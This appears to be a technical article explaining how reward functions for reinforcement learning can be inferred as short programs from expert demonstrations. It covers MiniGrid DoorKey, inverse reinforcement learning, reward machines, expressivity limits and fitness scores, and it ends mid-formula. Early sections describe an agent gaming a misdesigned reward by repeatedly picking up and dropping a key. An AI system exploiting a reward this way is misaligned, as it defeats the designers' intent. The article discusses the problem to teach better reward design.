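# Inferring reward functions for reinforcement learning by program synthesis from examples

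## What it means to infer a reward program from examples

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot controller or a game player, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after each step, and the reward function is the rule that produces it. For many tasks, this rule is hard to write by hand. One alternative is to collect examples of good behaviour and have a computer search for a short program that explains them. The resulting reward program is a reward function written as code, which reads the agent's situation or history and returns a number. This approach combines two older lines of research, inverse reinforcement learning and program synthesis.

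### A key, a door and a goal

MiniGrid is a collection of small grid worlds for testing learning algorithms. In its DoorKey task, documented on the Farama Foundation's *Door Key* page, an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door with it and walk to a green goal square. The task is simple, but it involves most of the difficulties of reward design.

A state is the condition of the world at one moment, including where the agent stands and which way it faces, where the key is, and whether the door is open, closed or locked. An action is what the agent does next. DoorKey has seven actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up an object, toggle the door, "drop" and "done". The last two are labeled "unused" because the task does not require them, though an agent can still drop the key. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run. The policy is the rule the agent uses to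 choose actions, usually written $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$.

What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards along a trajectory:

$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{n} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the reward function and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.67 now if it is 40 steps ahead, and about 0.13 if it is 200 steps ahead. Some authors drop the discount and fix the length of the run instead.

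DoorKey's built-in reward is zero on every step until the agent reaches the goal, so an agent that runs out of steps gets nothing. Reaching the goal earns 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed), which is 0.55 for an agent that uses half the allowed steps.

### Why people get rewards wrong

Researchers call a reward like this sparse, and agents learn slowly from it. An untrained agent acts more or less at random. To get a nonzero reward, it has to find the key, pick it up, carry it to the door, toggle the door while facing it and reach the goal, all by chance in a single run. Until that happens, a run in which it unlocks the door gets the same zero reward as one in which it only bumps into walls, so the learning algorithm has no basis for favoring either.

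The obvious remedy is to pay for progress along the way:

```
reward(trajectory):
    look at the latest event
        reached the goal   ->  1
        picked up the key  ->  0.3
        dropped the key    -> -0.1
        anything else      ->  0
```

An agent can exploit this sensible-looking reward by repeatedly picking up the key and dropping it, which earns 0.2 every two steps. With a hundred steps left, it can make 10 this way, or about 6.4 after discounting at 0.99, while the goal is worth 1. *Programmatic Reward Design by Example* (Zhou and Li, 2021) describes this loop in DoorKey, as well as the opposite danger that if the penalty for a redundant act such as closing the door is too high, a half-trained agent may learn to avoid the door permanently.

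Experts make such mistakes too. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 practitioners, of whom 92% had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. They then asked 30 experts to train the best agent they could in a small grid world where an agent must drink before it can eat and should spend as little time hungry as possible. A reward function in this world is just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, yet 53% of the experts chose numbers under which the best policy differed significantly from what they wanted. Booth and colleagues attribute this partly to the experts judging each state and action on its own merits, whereas the algorithm adds up the rewards over time. The key-dropping loop comes from the same error, since each line of the program scores a single event sensibly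 but the total rewards the wrong behavior.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell, proves that a designer can reward the agent for any change in a "potential", a score attached to states, without altering which policies are optimal. If picking up the key raises the potential, dropping it lowers the potential by the same amount, so the agent gains nothing by repeating the loop. The paper also proves that, apart from this and a positive rescaling of the whole reward, no other kind of addition preserves the optimal policies in general unless one knows more about the environment. The theorem removes one class of bug, but it doesn't show which potential would help the agent learn, and it assumes that the designer already has a correct reward to add to.

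### Working back from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning reverses the usual problem of finding behaviour that maximises a given reward. It starts from behaviour and looks for a reward that the behaviour would maximise. The founding paper, Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), covers both the convenient case in which the expert's whole policy is known and the realistic one in which the observer has only a finite set of trajectories, called demonstrations.

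The central obstacle is that many rewards fit the same behaviour, a problem Ng and Russell call degeneracy. For example, if a DoorKey expert goes straight to the key, the door and the goal, its behaviour fits a reward of 1 at the goal, 2 at the goal, or 1 at the goal plus 0.1 for first unlocking the door. It also fits a reward of zero everywhere, since every policy is then equally good.

A formula makes the difficulty plain. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, give the classical objective as

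$$\max_R \min_\pi \; J(\pi_E, R) - J(\pi, R)$$

where $J$ is the expected return, $\pi_E$ the expert's policy and $\pi$ the strongest rival under the candidate reward $R$. The rival may always copy the expert, so the difference can never rise above zero, and it reaches zero exactly when no policy beats the expert. The all-zero reward achieves that at once. Any working method therefore needs some further ground for choosing. Ng and Russell preferred rewards under which the expert beats other policies by as wide a margin as possible. Restricting the candidates to short programs in a small language is another such ground, though a short program can be degenerate too: "return 0" is about as short as they come.

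### Examples without answers

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of programs from requirements. In programming by example, the requirements are pairs of inputs and correct outputs. The best-known product is FlashFill, a feature of Excel since 2013. A user types a few cells the way they should look, and the software derives a small program that fills in the rest. *Introduction to Program Synthesis*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Solar-Lezama, 2018), uses the factorial function as an illustration. The example "6 gives 720" is consistent with an enormous number of functions. A user who also writes out the working, 6 × (5 × (4 × (3 × (2 × 1)))), rules out many of them. Researchers call this programming by demonstration.

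The word "demonstration" means something different in reinforcement learning than in programming by demonstration, where the user shows how the wanted program computes its answer. In reinforcement learning, a demonstration shows how an agent behaves, but not how the wanted program, the reward function, computes rewards. A DoorKey trajectory can be the input to a reward program, but it doesn't include the output, which is the reward the correct program would give at each step. Zhou and Li describe the difference by where the trajectories come from. They assume that an unknown expert produced them and that the expert's policy is optimal under some completion of the reward program.

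This changes how a synthesiser can test a candidate program. Given input and output pairs, it runs the program and rejects it if any output differs from the expected one. An expert's trajectory comes with no expected rewards to compare against. If the expert picks up the key once, unlocks the door and reaches the goal, the broken program above returns a total of 1.3, while a program that rewards only reaching the goal returns 1, and there is no way to mark either total right or wrong. The demonstration also can't reveal the fault in the broken program, because the expert never drops the key and so the faulty line never runs.

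Such a flaw shows up only when one works out what an agent maximising the reward would do. Testing a reward program properly means finding the behaviour it favours and comparing that with the expert's. This may require a full training run for each candidate, which is impractical in a search over thousands of programs. Practical methods use checks that need less computation, such as whether the program gives more reward to the expert's trajectories than to those of a random or half-trained agent. This check can catch the key-dropping loop only if some of those other trajectories contain it.

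### What a program is supposed to buy

Most recent work on inverse reinforcement learning represents the reward as a neural network. Researchers who prefer programs expect several advantages, each of which needs testing.

They expect to need fewer examples, because a narrow language leaves fewer wrong answers. Solar-Lezama gives an example from ordinary synthesis. In a small language for manipulating lists, the shortest program that turns the numbers 1 to 8 into 8 to 1 is the correct reversal program, so one example is enough. Something similar seems to happen in DoorKey. When Zhou and Li cut the demonstrations from ten to one, their method needed no more interaction with the environment to train a good agent, while two neural methods they ran for comparison ended with returns close to zero. This comparison somewhat overstates the program's advantage, because an engineer had already written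 its structure, including the list of events that matter, so much of the knowledge about the task came from a person and not from the demonstrations.

Readability is the most commonly cited advantage of reward programs. Sapora and colleagues argue that deep networks yield opaque rewards, whereas anyone who can program can inspect and check a reward written as code. Even some supporters of the approach have doubts. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) finds that the rewards from Eureka, a prominent code-writing system, lack interpretability and compositional structure, so writing a reward as code evidently doesn't guarantee that people can interpret it. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that if the variables available to the program leave out something important about the task, the reward can be precisely specified and still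 misaligned with what people wanted. Someone reading the code may well miss this problem because nothing in the code shows that a variable is missing.

A reward program built from tests such as "the door was just unlocked" should also transfer to larger versions of the task, because these tests do not depend on the size of the grid. Zhou and Li used a program learned in an 8×8 grid to train agents in a larger one. These agents reached high performance with less experience than agents trained on the built-in reward. This is good evidence that the program transfers to a larger grid, but not that it would transfer to a task with different rules.

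Programs can also be constrained. An engineer can require that no reward exceed the reward for reaching the goal, and the search will discard or penalise programs that break the rule. Imposing the same rule on a neural network is much harder because no single number inside it represents the reward for picking up the key. Constraints only help against mistakes that someone anticipated.

### Two neighbouring problems

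Synthesising a program that serves as the policy itself, mapping states to actions, is a separate subject. A policy for DoorKey must be able to find the key in any layout, while the reward program only has to recognise that the agent has found it. Sapora and colleagues argue that rewards are often far simpler to express than the policies that maximise them. Zhou and Li argue for working on rewards on practical grounds, because a good one can benefit many different training methods.

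The other related approach is easier to confuse with reward inference because its output looks the same. Several systems have a language model write reward code from a verbal description of the task, without any expert demonstrations. Eureka receives the environment's source code and a task description, writes a reward function, and revises it using training statistics. According to *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, Eureka's rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. Text2Reward works from a compact representation of the environment and refines its code with human feedback. Sapora and colleagues note that Eureka needs the true reward signal to judge its own attempts, which someone with only demonstrations lacks. Some systems combine the two approaches. The survey on progress rewards describes ELEMENTAL, in which a vision-language model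 writes the features and inverse reinforcement learning combines them into a reward.

### From 2000 to the present

Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998, and his paper with Ng followed two years later. For some time afterwards, a person usually supplied the features and an algorithm inferred a weight for each. From the mid-2010s, deep networks replaced the hand-made features, which made the methods far more scalable but their rewards much harder to read.

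Sketching came from programming-languages research and was the subject of Armando Solar-Lezama's 2008 doctoral thesis at Berkeley. A sketch is a program with holes, in which the programmer writes the structure and a synthesiser fills in the details. In the smallest example from Solar-Lezama (2009), *The Sketching Approach to Program Synthesis*, the programmer writes "x times blank" and requires the result to equal x + x, and the synthesiser puts a 2 in the blank. This requirement is crucial because the synthesiser can use it to check whether any candidate is correct.

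Zhou and Li combined the two lines of research in a paper released in 2021 and published at the AAAI conference in 2022. In their method, an engineer writes a reward program but leaves the reward amounts blank, and demonstrations replace the specification that a programmer would otherwise write.

Language models entered this part of the field in 2025. Sapora and colleagues at Apple built a system that gives a language model expert and random trajectories, with no description of the task, and has it write and revise a reward function in Python. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) introduces FLORA, which applies a related idea to real robots. FLORA learns from a small set of demonstrations and uses motion in camera images, where earlier systems relied on a simulator's internal variables. A language model proposes the program's structure, and a separate numerical optimiser sets the constants. A sketch divides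 the work in the same way, but Zhou and Li relied on an engineer to write the structure.

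## Choose the language the reward programs are written in

A search for a reward program needs a domain-specific language, which is a small programming language for one kind of task. The language determines which programs are possible, so if it can't express the right reward, the search won't find it, however many demonstrations it has. The essay *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* suggests judging a language for goals by how much it can express and how intuitive people find it. In program synthesis, the language's size matters too, because each addition multiplies the number of programs to search.

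The DoorKey task is simple enough to describe in any of the usual languages, from a sum of features to Python, but these languages differ in which other tasks they can express.

### Weighted sums and formulas

In a weighted sum of features, an engineer lists measurable events and the search chooses only the weights. A DoorKey reward might be

$$r = 1\cdot\text{goal} + 0.3\cdot\text{unlock} + 0.3\cdot\text{pickup} - 0.3\cdot\text{drop}$$

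where each feature is 1 if the event happened on the latest step and 0 otherwise. The penalty for dropping the key matches the reward for picking it up, which closes the key-dropping loop.

A weighted sum can't make how much one feature adds to the reward depend on another feature. Suppose the only features are "toggled the door" and "carrying the key", and the agent should get a reward of 0.3 for toggling the door while carrying the key and 0 otherwise. Toggling without the key must give 0, so the first weight is 0. Carrying the key without toggling must also give 0, so the second weight is 0, and then doing both gives 0 too. The engineer can add "toggled while carrying the key" as a feature, but then a person, rather than the search, has found the combination.

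A formula over the current state can express it. The language supplies predicates, which are yes-or-no tests, and connectives such as "and" and "or" to join them:

```
reached the goal                                     ->  1
toggled the door and carrying key and door locked    ->  0.3
anything else                                        ->  0
```

The agent can collect the 0.3 only once, because a MiniGrid door stays unlocked. Zhou and Li depart from the weighted sum in a similar way. Their sketches allow blanks in the conditions as well as in the reward amounts, so the reward is no longer linear in the numbers the search must find, unlike in most inverse reinforcement learning.

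A formula in this language cannot reward only the first pickup of the key. If the agent drops the key where it found it and picks it up again, the state and action are the same as the first time, so the formula must give the same reward. Researchers call a reward Markovian if it depends only on the latest step.

### Tasks that no Markovian reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked whether choosing the right reward values can always get around this restriction. In their main definition, a task is a set of acceptable policies. A reward expresses the task if all the acceptable policies earn the best possible return and every other policy earns less. They prove that some tasks have no such Markovian reward, and that the same is true when a task is a ranking of policies or of trajectories.

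Their small example has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose a different action in each state. Picture two rooms with buttons A and B in both. The acceptable policies are AB (A in the first room, B in the second) and BA. The arithmetic is easiest if the agent alternates between the rooms whatever it presses. The return of a policy that presses $x$ in the first room and $y$ in the second is then

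$$V(xy) = \frac{r_1(x) + \gamma\, r_2(y)}{1-\gamma^2}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards for a press in each room. It follows that

$$V(AB) + V(BA) = V(AA) + V(BB)$$

because both sides contain the same four rewards. If AB and BA both earn the best possible return, AA and BB must earn it too. Any Markovian reward that makes the two acceptable policies optimal therefore makes the unacceptable ones optimal as well.

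In another of their examples, an agent in a grid world should always move in the same direction, and any of the four directions is acceptable. If the state is just the agent's position, no Markovian reward gives the four acceptable policies higher value than all the others.

Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and found such inexpressible tasks in nearly every setting they tried. The share of sets they could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. It was higher when they let the acceptable policies differ in return, provided each still had a higher return than every unacceptable one.

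They also give an algorithm that decides whether a task is expressible in a given finite environment and, if it is, returns a reward. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows manageably with the size of the problem, but it must be allowed to use any real number as a reward. They prove that a variant with a finite set of reward amounts is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm for it is known. This matters for languages that offer only a few reward amounts. They also show that a task can be expressible in each of two environments even when no single reward works in both, so a program written for one grid may not work in another.

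The result limits learning from demonstrations less than it seems to. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some Markovian reward. One such reward gives 1 when the agent does what the expert would do and 0 otherwise. But this reward only copies the expert's policy, and it provides no useful guidance in a grid the expert never visited.

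Skalse and Abate prefer a stricter test, in which the reward must rank all policies correctly, because training rarely reaches the optimal policy. Markovian rewards fail this test on most tasks that combine several objectives other than by a weighted sum. They also fail on tasks that call for caution, such as preferring a certain 5 points to a 50% chance of 11, and on most tasks that depend on what the agent could have done, such as "always be able to return to the start".

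### Reward machines

A reward machine adds memory. It is a finite automaton, a diagram of nodes and arrows in which one node is active at a time and events in the environment move the activity along the arrows. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define a simple reward machine over a set $P$ of events. It has five parts. Three describe the diagram: the nodes $U$, of which there are finitely many, the node $u_0$ where every run begins, and the terminal nodes $F$ where a run ends. The other two are functions:

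$$\delta_u : U \times 2^P \to U \cup F \qquad\qquad \delta_r : U \times 2^P \to \mathbb{R}$$

Here $2^P$ is the set of all subsets of $P$, which is needed because several events can happen at once. A separate labelling function $L(s, a, s')$ maps each raw step to the set of events that occurred in it. If the machine is in node $u$ and the label is $\sigma$, the agent receives $\delta_r(u,\sigma)$ and the machine moves to $\delta_u(u,\sigma)$. In the more general version, each node holds a Markovian reward function instead of single numbers, so a one-node machine can represent any Markovian reward.

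For DoorKey, three nodes and a terminal node are enough:

| Node | Event | Next node | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key yet | picked up the key | Key found | 0.3 |
| Key found | unlocked the door | Door unlocked | 0.3 |
| Door unlocked | reached the goal | End | 1 |

Any other event leaves the machine at its current node and gives no reward. Picking up the key a second time gives no reward because the machine has already left the only node that rewards it. Memory also solves the two-room task, since a machine can move to a different node for each button pressed in the first room and then reward only the other button in the second room.

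The same grid position can call for different behaviour depending on what has already happened, so a policy for this machine takes both the state and the active node as input. The reward is Markovian in the state and node together, but not in the state alone. *RM-VLM* (2026) describes the nodes as external memory.

A reward machine cannot count without limit. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that it can distinguish two histories only if some regular expression does, and regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text, have no unlimited counter. For example, a reward machine cannot express the DoorKey task "after unlocking the door, reach the goal in no more steps than it took to unlock it". *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) notes that a reward machine also cannot represent noisy rewards, because it outputs fixed numbers. Noise matters mainly to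 someone trying to recover a machine from rewards observed in the real world.

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a common alternative for tasks with stages. It has operators for "next", "always", "eventually" and "until", and each formula is true or false of a whole trajectory. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) ranks reward machines below LTL because they cannot specify properties of infinite sequences. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating objectives by the policy rankings each can produce, and finds that LTL and reward machines can each produce rankings the other cannot. An LTL formula can only mark a run as a success or a failure, so it cannot put three deterministic policies in strict order in a deterministic environment.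 A reward machine with discounting cannot capture "eventually the door is open" in a run that never ends. A policy that tries the door with a tiny probability on each step is certain to succeed, while one that never tries always fails. The reward machine cannot reproduce this jump because a small change in the policy changes its discounted return only slightly.

Runs in DoorKey end after a fixed number of steps, so the disagreement matters little there in practice. According to *Skill Machines* (2022), LTL over finite runs can be converted into reward machines that give a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise.

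### Counters and symbolic conditions

*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds counters to the reward machine. Each transition can raise or lower a counter and can depend on whether the counter is zero. In the paper's running example, an agent must visit a place marked A some number of times, which varies between runs, then B once, then C as many times as it visited A. A machine with two ordinary nodes and one counter can express this task, which is beyond any plain reward machine.

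The timed DoorKey task is just as short. In each node, the first line that applies is the one that counts:

```
before unlocking:  door unlocked         ->  go to "after unlocking"
                   any other step        ->  counter + 1
after unlocking:   reached the goal      ->  reward 1, end
                   counter at 0          ->  reward 0, end
                   any other step        ->  counter - 1
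```

It is a flawed reward because an agent can gain extra time by moving slowly on the way to the door. A richer language lets designers make familiar mistakes like this one in new ways.

When a run has a step limit, a plain machine could do the same job with one node for every possible count. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) points out that numerical tasks can then need many nodes and transitions. Its language avoids this by using variables and memory, though exactly how much the language can express is an open question.

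Counters also make the learning problem larger, because the agent has to take their values into account when it acts. With a limit of 500 steps, a single counter can multiply the number of distinct situations by 500.

Another extension puts symbolic conditions on the machine's transitions. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) replaces the labelling function with logical conditions on the environment state itself, such as "within three squares of the door". Zhou and Li (2022), in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, also put predicates on the transitions, and they leave the reward amounts as symbols and infer their values from the demonstrations.

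A reward machine with one counter cannot check that an agent walks back from the goal along exactly the path it came by. The number of configurations the machine can be in after $n$ steps grows only linearly with $n$, while the number of possible paths grows exponentially. A machine with a stack can check this, because a stack returns items in the reverse of the order they were stored. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ranks machines with one stack as strictly more expressive than machines with one counter, and machines with two or more counters as more expressive than both, since two counters can simulate any computer. With two or more counters, the remaining limit is the set of predicates the machine can use. For example, it cannot reward an agent for fetching the red key if no predicate records a key's colour.

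### Temporal operators, scoring rules and Python

*Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024) presents a language built around a vocabulary for describing games that people invent in a room full of toys. A program must have "preferences" that describe what should happen and a scoring rule that turns those events into points. It can also specify how to set up the room and when the game ends.

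Inside a preference, the operator "then" looks for an unbroken sequence of states that satisfies several conditions in order. "Once" requires a condition to hold in a single state, and "hold" requires it in every state until the next condition takes over. "Hold-while" does the same but also requires other things to happen in the meantime, in a given order. A throw is a ball in the hand, then a ball moving and not in the hand, then a ball at rest:

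```
(then (once (agent_holds ball))
      (hold (and (not (agent_holds ball)) (in_motion ball)))
      (once (not (in_motion ball))))
```

The scoring rules count how often a preference came true and combine the counts with arithmetic. They can count every success, only whether there was one at all, or one for each different object. With a few predicates exchanged for DoorKey's, a reward for the door and the goal looks like this:

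```
(preference unlocked
  (then (once (agent_holds key))
        (hold (agent_holds key))
        (once (open door))))
(preference finished (at-end (on goal agent)))
(scoring (+ (* 0.3 (count-once unlocked)) (count-once finished)))
```

This language is more convenient than a machine with two counters but not strictly more powerful. It cannot carry a number from one event to the next, so it cannot express the rule "each throw must land further away than the one before."

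Unrestricted Python removes that limit, and a program can call whatever tools it likes:

```
def reward(trajectory):
    if not reached_goal(trajectory):
        return 0
    return shortest_solution(trajectory[0]) / steps_taken(trajectory)
```

This reward is 1 for a run of the shortest possible length, which a path planner computes, and less for a longer run. Between these extremes, one of Zhou and Li's sketches stores a set of door coordinates and makes the reward for opening a door depend on whether the agent has found the key. That rule takes a few lines to write in a general-purpose language but is very awkward to express as an automaton.

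Even a reward program written in Python cannot express every objective if it gives each trajectory a number and the agent maximises the average. Subramani and colleagues give the example of wanting an event to happen with at least some threshold probability and not caring about anything above it. If the threshold is 50%, policies that succeed 50% and 90% of the time should be equally good, but a program that scores success above failure gives the second a higher average. Such objectives violate the standard axioms of rational choice, and Subramani and colleagues leave open whether the objectives are unreasonable or the axioms are too strict.

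### What people's goals require

We can work out from theory what each language cannot express, but not how often people would need it. Davidson and colleagues have some evidence on this. They recruited people online to explore a simulated child's bedroom with balls, blocks, a bin and furniture. Each participant invented a single-player game with a score, described the setup, play and scoring in plain words, and could then try the game and revise it. Of the 192 people they contacted, 114 finished, and 98 games remained after exclusions.

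The researchers translated the games by hand. They started from PDDL, an established language for planning problems, and revised the grammar as they translated, adding constructs when a game needed something PDDL lacked. The language therefore covers these games partly because it was built to. They left out two games as too complex to model, one of which referred to the interface and controls. They also mention that abstract goals, such as doing well in school, are harder because they have no obvious program.

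People used some of the final language's roughly two dozen predicates much more often than others. "The agent holds this" appears 327 times and "this is in motion" 312 times, followed by "on" with 165 and "in" with 121, while others, such as "broken" and "the agent crouches", appear twice each. The researchers also counted structures, meaning a temporal operator together with the condition inside it, ignoring which objects were involved. They found 126, half of which occur only once. The five most common make up 47.5% of all uses. The most common, with 62 uses, is the middle part of a throw, in which an object moves while nobody holds it.

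These games need memory because a throw is a sequence of states, which no formula over a single state can recognise. They seldom seem to need the full power of a counting machine. Davidson and colleagues run their programs by compiling them into a state machine modelled on the reward machine, and scoring a point per ball takes no counter because the rewards add up. Plain reward machines would still be clumsy for some scoring rules. For example, to reward the use of each of ten blocks only once, a machine needs a node for every subset of blocks already used, which is 1,024 nodes.

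A grammar with only the most common structures would be small and cover most of what people wrote, but without the long tail of rarer structures, many games would lose a detail that their inventors cared about.

### The price in search

Take a language with six predicates and the connectives "and" and "or". If $N(d)$ is the number of formulas with at most $d$ levels of nesting, then $N(0) = 6$ and

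$$N(d) = 6 + 2\,N(d-1)^2$$

because a formula is either a predicate or one of two connectives with a smaller formula on each side. For a reward machine with $u$ nodes that reads one of $p$ symbols at each step, there are $u^{up}$ ways to draw the arrows, since each combination of node and symbol can lead to any of the $u$ nodes.

| Language | Size | Candidates | Examples needed if each rules out half |
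|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas, 6 predicates | depth 0 | 6 | 3 |
| | depth 1 | 78 | 7 |
| | depth 2 | 12,174 | 14 |
| | depth 3 | about 296 million | 29 |
| Reward machines | 3 nodes, 4 symbols | 531,441 | 20 |
| | 4 nodes, 5 symbols | about 10¹² | 40 |

A computer that checks a million candidates per second takes five minutes to check the depth-three formulas and almost two weeks to check the larger machines.

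The table overstates the problem because it counts many equivalent candidates separately. "A and B" is the same test as "B and A", and only 36 of the 78 formulas of depth one are distinct. Six predicates combined with "and" and "or" yield only 7,828,352 distinct tests, however deep the nesting, so discarding duplicates leaves far fewer candidates to check. But the table also understates the problem, because the machine counts leave out the reward amounts and assume that events occur one at a time. If four events can occur in any combination, there are 16 labels instead of four symbols, and about 8 × 10²² machines with three nodes are possible.

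Most programs in an expressive language are also nonsense. Davidson and colleagues drew 6,144,000 random programs from their grammar, with probabilities fitted to the human games. They tested these programs for basic coherence, such as whether a program uses every variable it declares and includes every preference in its scoring or ending rules. Only 11 of the random programs passed, compared with all 98 human games.

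Their goal generator can still search such a language, using a learned score to rank programs and an evolutionary search to find them. The score is a weighted sum of 89 features of the program text, such as its size, its redundancy and whether its parts refer to the same objects. To set the weights, the researchers made 1,024 corrupted copies of each human game by deleting a random part and regrowing it from the grammar, then trained the score to rank the originals higher. The evolutionary search mutates and recombines programs and keeps the best one found in each of 2,000 categories of game. It filled all 2,000 categories with programs that pass the coherence check, while plain sampling reached only 251, even when programs didn't have to pass.

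One hundred people then rated a selection of the games without knowing where they came from. In categories that also contained a human game, the generated games did not differ significantly from the human ones on any of seven measures, including fun and human likeness. In categories without a human game, raters found the generated games less fun, less human-like and harder to understand. The raters agreed only weakly, so the first comparison is modest evidence that the generated games match the human ones.

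The generator creates goals rather than inferring them from behaviour. Its score measures how closely a program resembles one a person would write, not whether the program explains a given trajectory. Davidson and colleagues suggest using their programs as a prior for inferring goals, which would let a search favour plausible programs before any behaviour is observed. Later work on inferring goals from ball launches uses a similar idea.

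### Narrow or wide

The last column of the table gives a rough rule for choosing. Identifying one program among $N$ takes about $\log_2 N$ examples if each eliminates half of the remaining candidates. Demonstrations usually eliminate fewer. Ten runs by the same expert through similar grids repeat much of the same information, and a run that picks up the key once is consistent with both rewarding every pickup and rewarding only the first. With one to ten demonstrations, the realistic choices are a sketch whose structure an engineer has written, or shallow formulas over a few well-chosen predicates. A language with temporal operators becomes reasonable with dozens of varied demonstrations, negative trajectories that show what to avoid, or a good prior over programs.

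In ordinary program synthesis, a more expressive language can make the synthesiser perform worse. *Overfitting in Synthesis* (2019) ran 180 benchmark problems with grammars of different sizes and compared successful runs on the same problem. In 65% of the pairs, the synthesiser did worse with the more expressive grammar. Most of the decline came from the larger search space, but some came from overfitting, where the synthesiser proposes complicated programs that fit the examples so far and fail on the next. In one problem, the number of rounds of proposal and correction rose from 19 to 88 as the grammar grew. Those experiments had a specification that exposed each bad program, so overfitting only slowed the synthesis. With demonstrations alone, an overfitted program may go unnoticed and be used to train the agent.

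This favours starting with a small language and widening it when there is a reason to. It is hard to recognise when to widen it, because a search always returns its best candidate, even when every candidate is wrong. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) found this problem even in methods that track their own uncertainty, because they estimate which of the available objectives is correct without checking whether any of them is. The paper proposes measuring how well the available objectives can explain the person's input, and relying less on that input when they explain it poorly. This approach was tested on a robot arm with seven joints.

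For reward programs, the equivalent is to check how well the best program does in absolute terms. If it still ranks many negative trajectories above the expert's, and allowing longer programs hardly helps, the language probably lacks something. The expert may also have made mistakes, but these tend to be scattered, whereas a missing construct leaves the same behaviour unexplained in run after run. Another warning sign is a program that needs an extra clause for every new demonstration, because it is listing the examples instead of explaining them.

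It is sometimes possible to prove that a reward language is too limited. If every predicate has the same value at every step of a wanted and an unwanted trajectory, no program built from those predicates can tell the two apart. Suppose a DoorKey expert always puts the key down before walking to the goal, and no predicate records whether the agent is holding it. The expert's runs may then look identical to those of an agent that keeps the key. Deeper nesting, more nodes and extra counters won't help. The language needs a new predicate, which an engineer can write or, in some systems, a model can learn from raw data. When the predicates do differ but the reward must be Markovian, Abel and colleagues' algorithm can determine whether a suitable reward exists for a small environment with known rules, provided someone can specify which policies are acceptable.

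The easiest way to test the language, before running any search, is to describe a dozen wanted and unwanted behaviours in plain words and try to write a reward for each by hand, revising the grammar as Davidson and colleagues did. If a person who knows the answer cannot write it in the language, the search cannot find it either.

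## Score how well a reward program explains the behaviour

Every search ranks candidate programs by a score, called fitness. Demonstrations don't include rewards, so fitness measures how well a program explains the expert's behaviour. Researchers have proposed several formulas for this, which differ in which programs they accept and how much computation they require.

A tiny version of DoorKey makes the differences visible. Suppose a run can go only three ways, all equally available to the agent. In T1 it picks up the key, unlocks the door and reaches the goal. In T2 it picks up the key, drops it and picks it up again. In T3 it wanders about. The expert always produces T1, and there is no discounting. Four programs compete to explain this:

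| Program | Total for T1 | Total for T2 | Total for T3 | Does any run beat T1? | Likelihood of T1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1 for reaching the goal | 1 | 0 | 0 | no | 0.576 |
| B: 1, once, for having the key | 1 | 1 | 0 | no, but T2 ties | 0.422 |
| C: 1 for every pickup | 1 | 2 | 0 | yes, T2 | 0.245 |
| D: always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no, all three tie | 0.333 |

### No policy should beat the expert

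The oldest criterion is that the expert's policy $\pi_E$ should earn at least as much as every other policy:

$$J(\pi_E, R) \ge J(\pi, R) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

Program C fails, because an agent maximising it would choose T2. The other three pass, D trivially.

When the observer knows the expert's whole policy, the test reduces to a set of linear inequalities. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives them from the Bellman equations, which relate the value of a state to the values of the states that follow it. For a reward that depends only on the state, the condition is

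$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a$$

Here $R$ lists the reward of each state, $P_a$ holds the probabilities of moving between states under action $a$, and $a_1$ is the action the expert takes in each state. The product $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$ is the expert's expected return from each state. The inequality therefore means that no one-step departure from the expert's policy leads to better states on average, which is enough to make the policy optimal.

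A pass-or-fail test can't rank A above D, but a score based on the expert's winning margin can, because T1 beats the runner-up by 1 under A and by 0 under B and D. Doubling every reward doubles the margin, so comparing margins makes sense only if the language caps the size of rewards. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends margins when one reward is clearly better than the alternatives. Margins work less well when the expert sometimes makes mistakes, because there may be no reward that makes the behaviour both optimal and clearly better than everything else.

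### How probable the demonstrations are

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the pass-or-fail test with a probability. They required the model's runs to match the expert's average feature counts, such as miles of motorway per trip. Many distributions over runs do that, so they chose the one with the greatest entropy, which favours no run over another beyond what the match requires. It has the form

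$$p(\tau \mid R) = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{Z(R)}, \qquad Z(R) = \sum_{\tau'} e^{R(\tau')}$$

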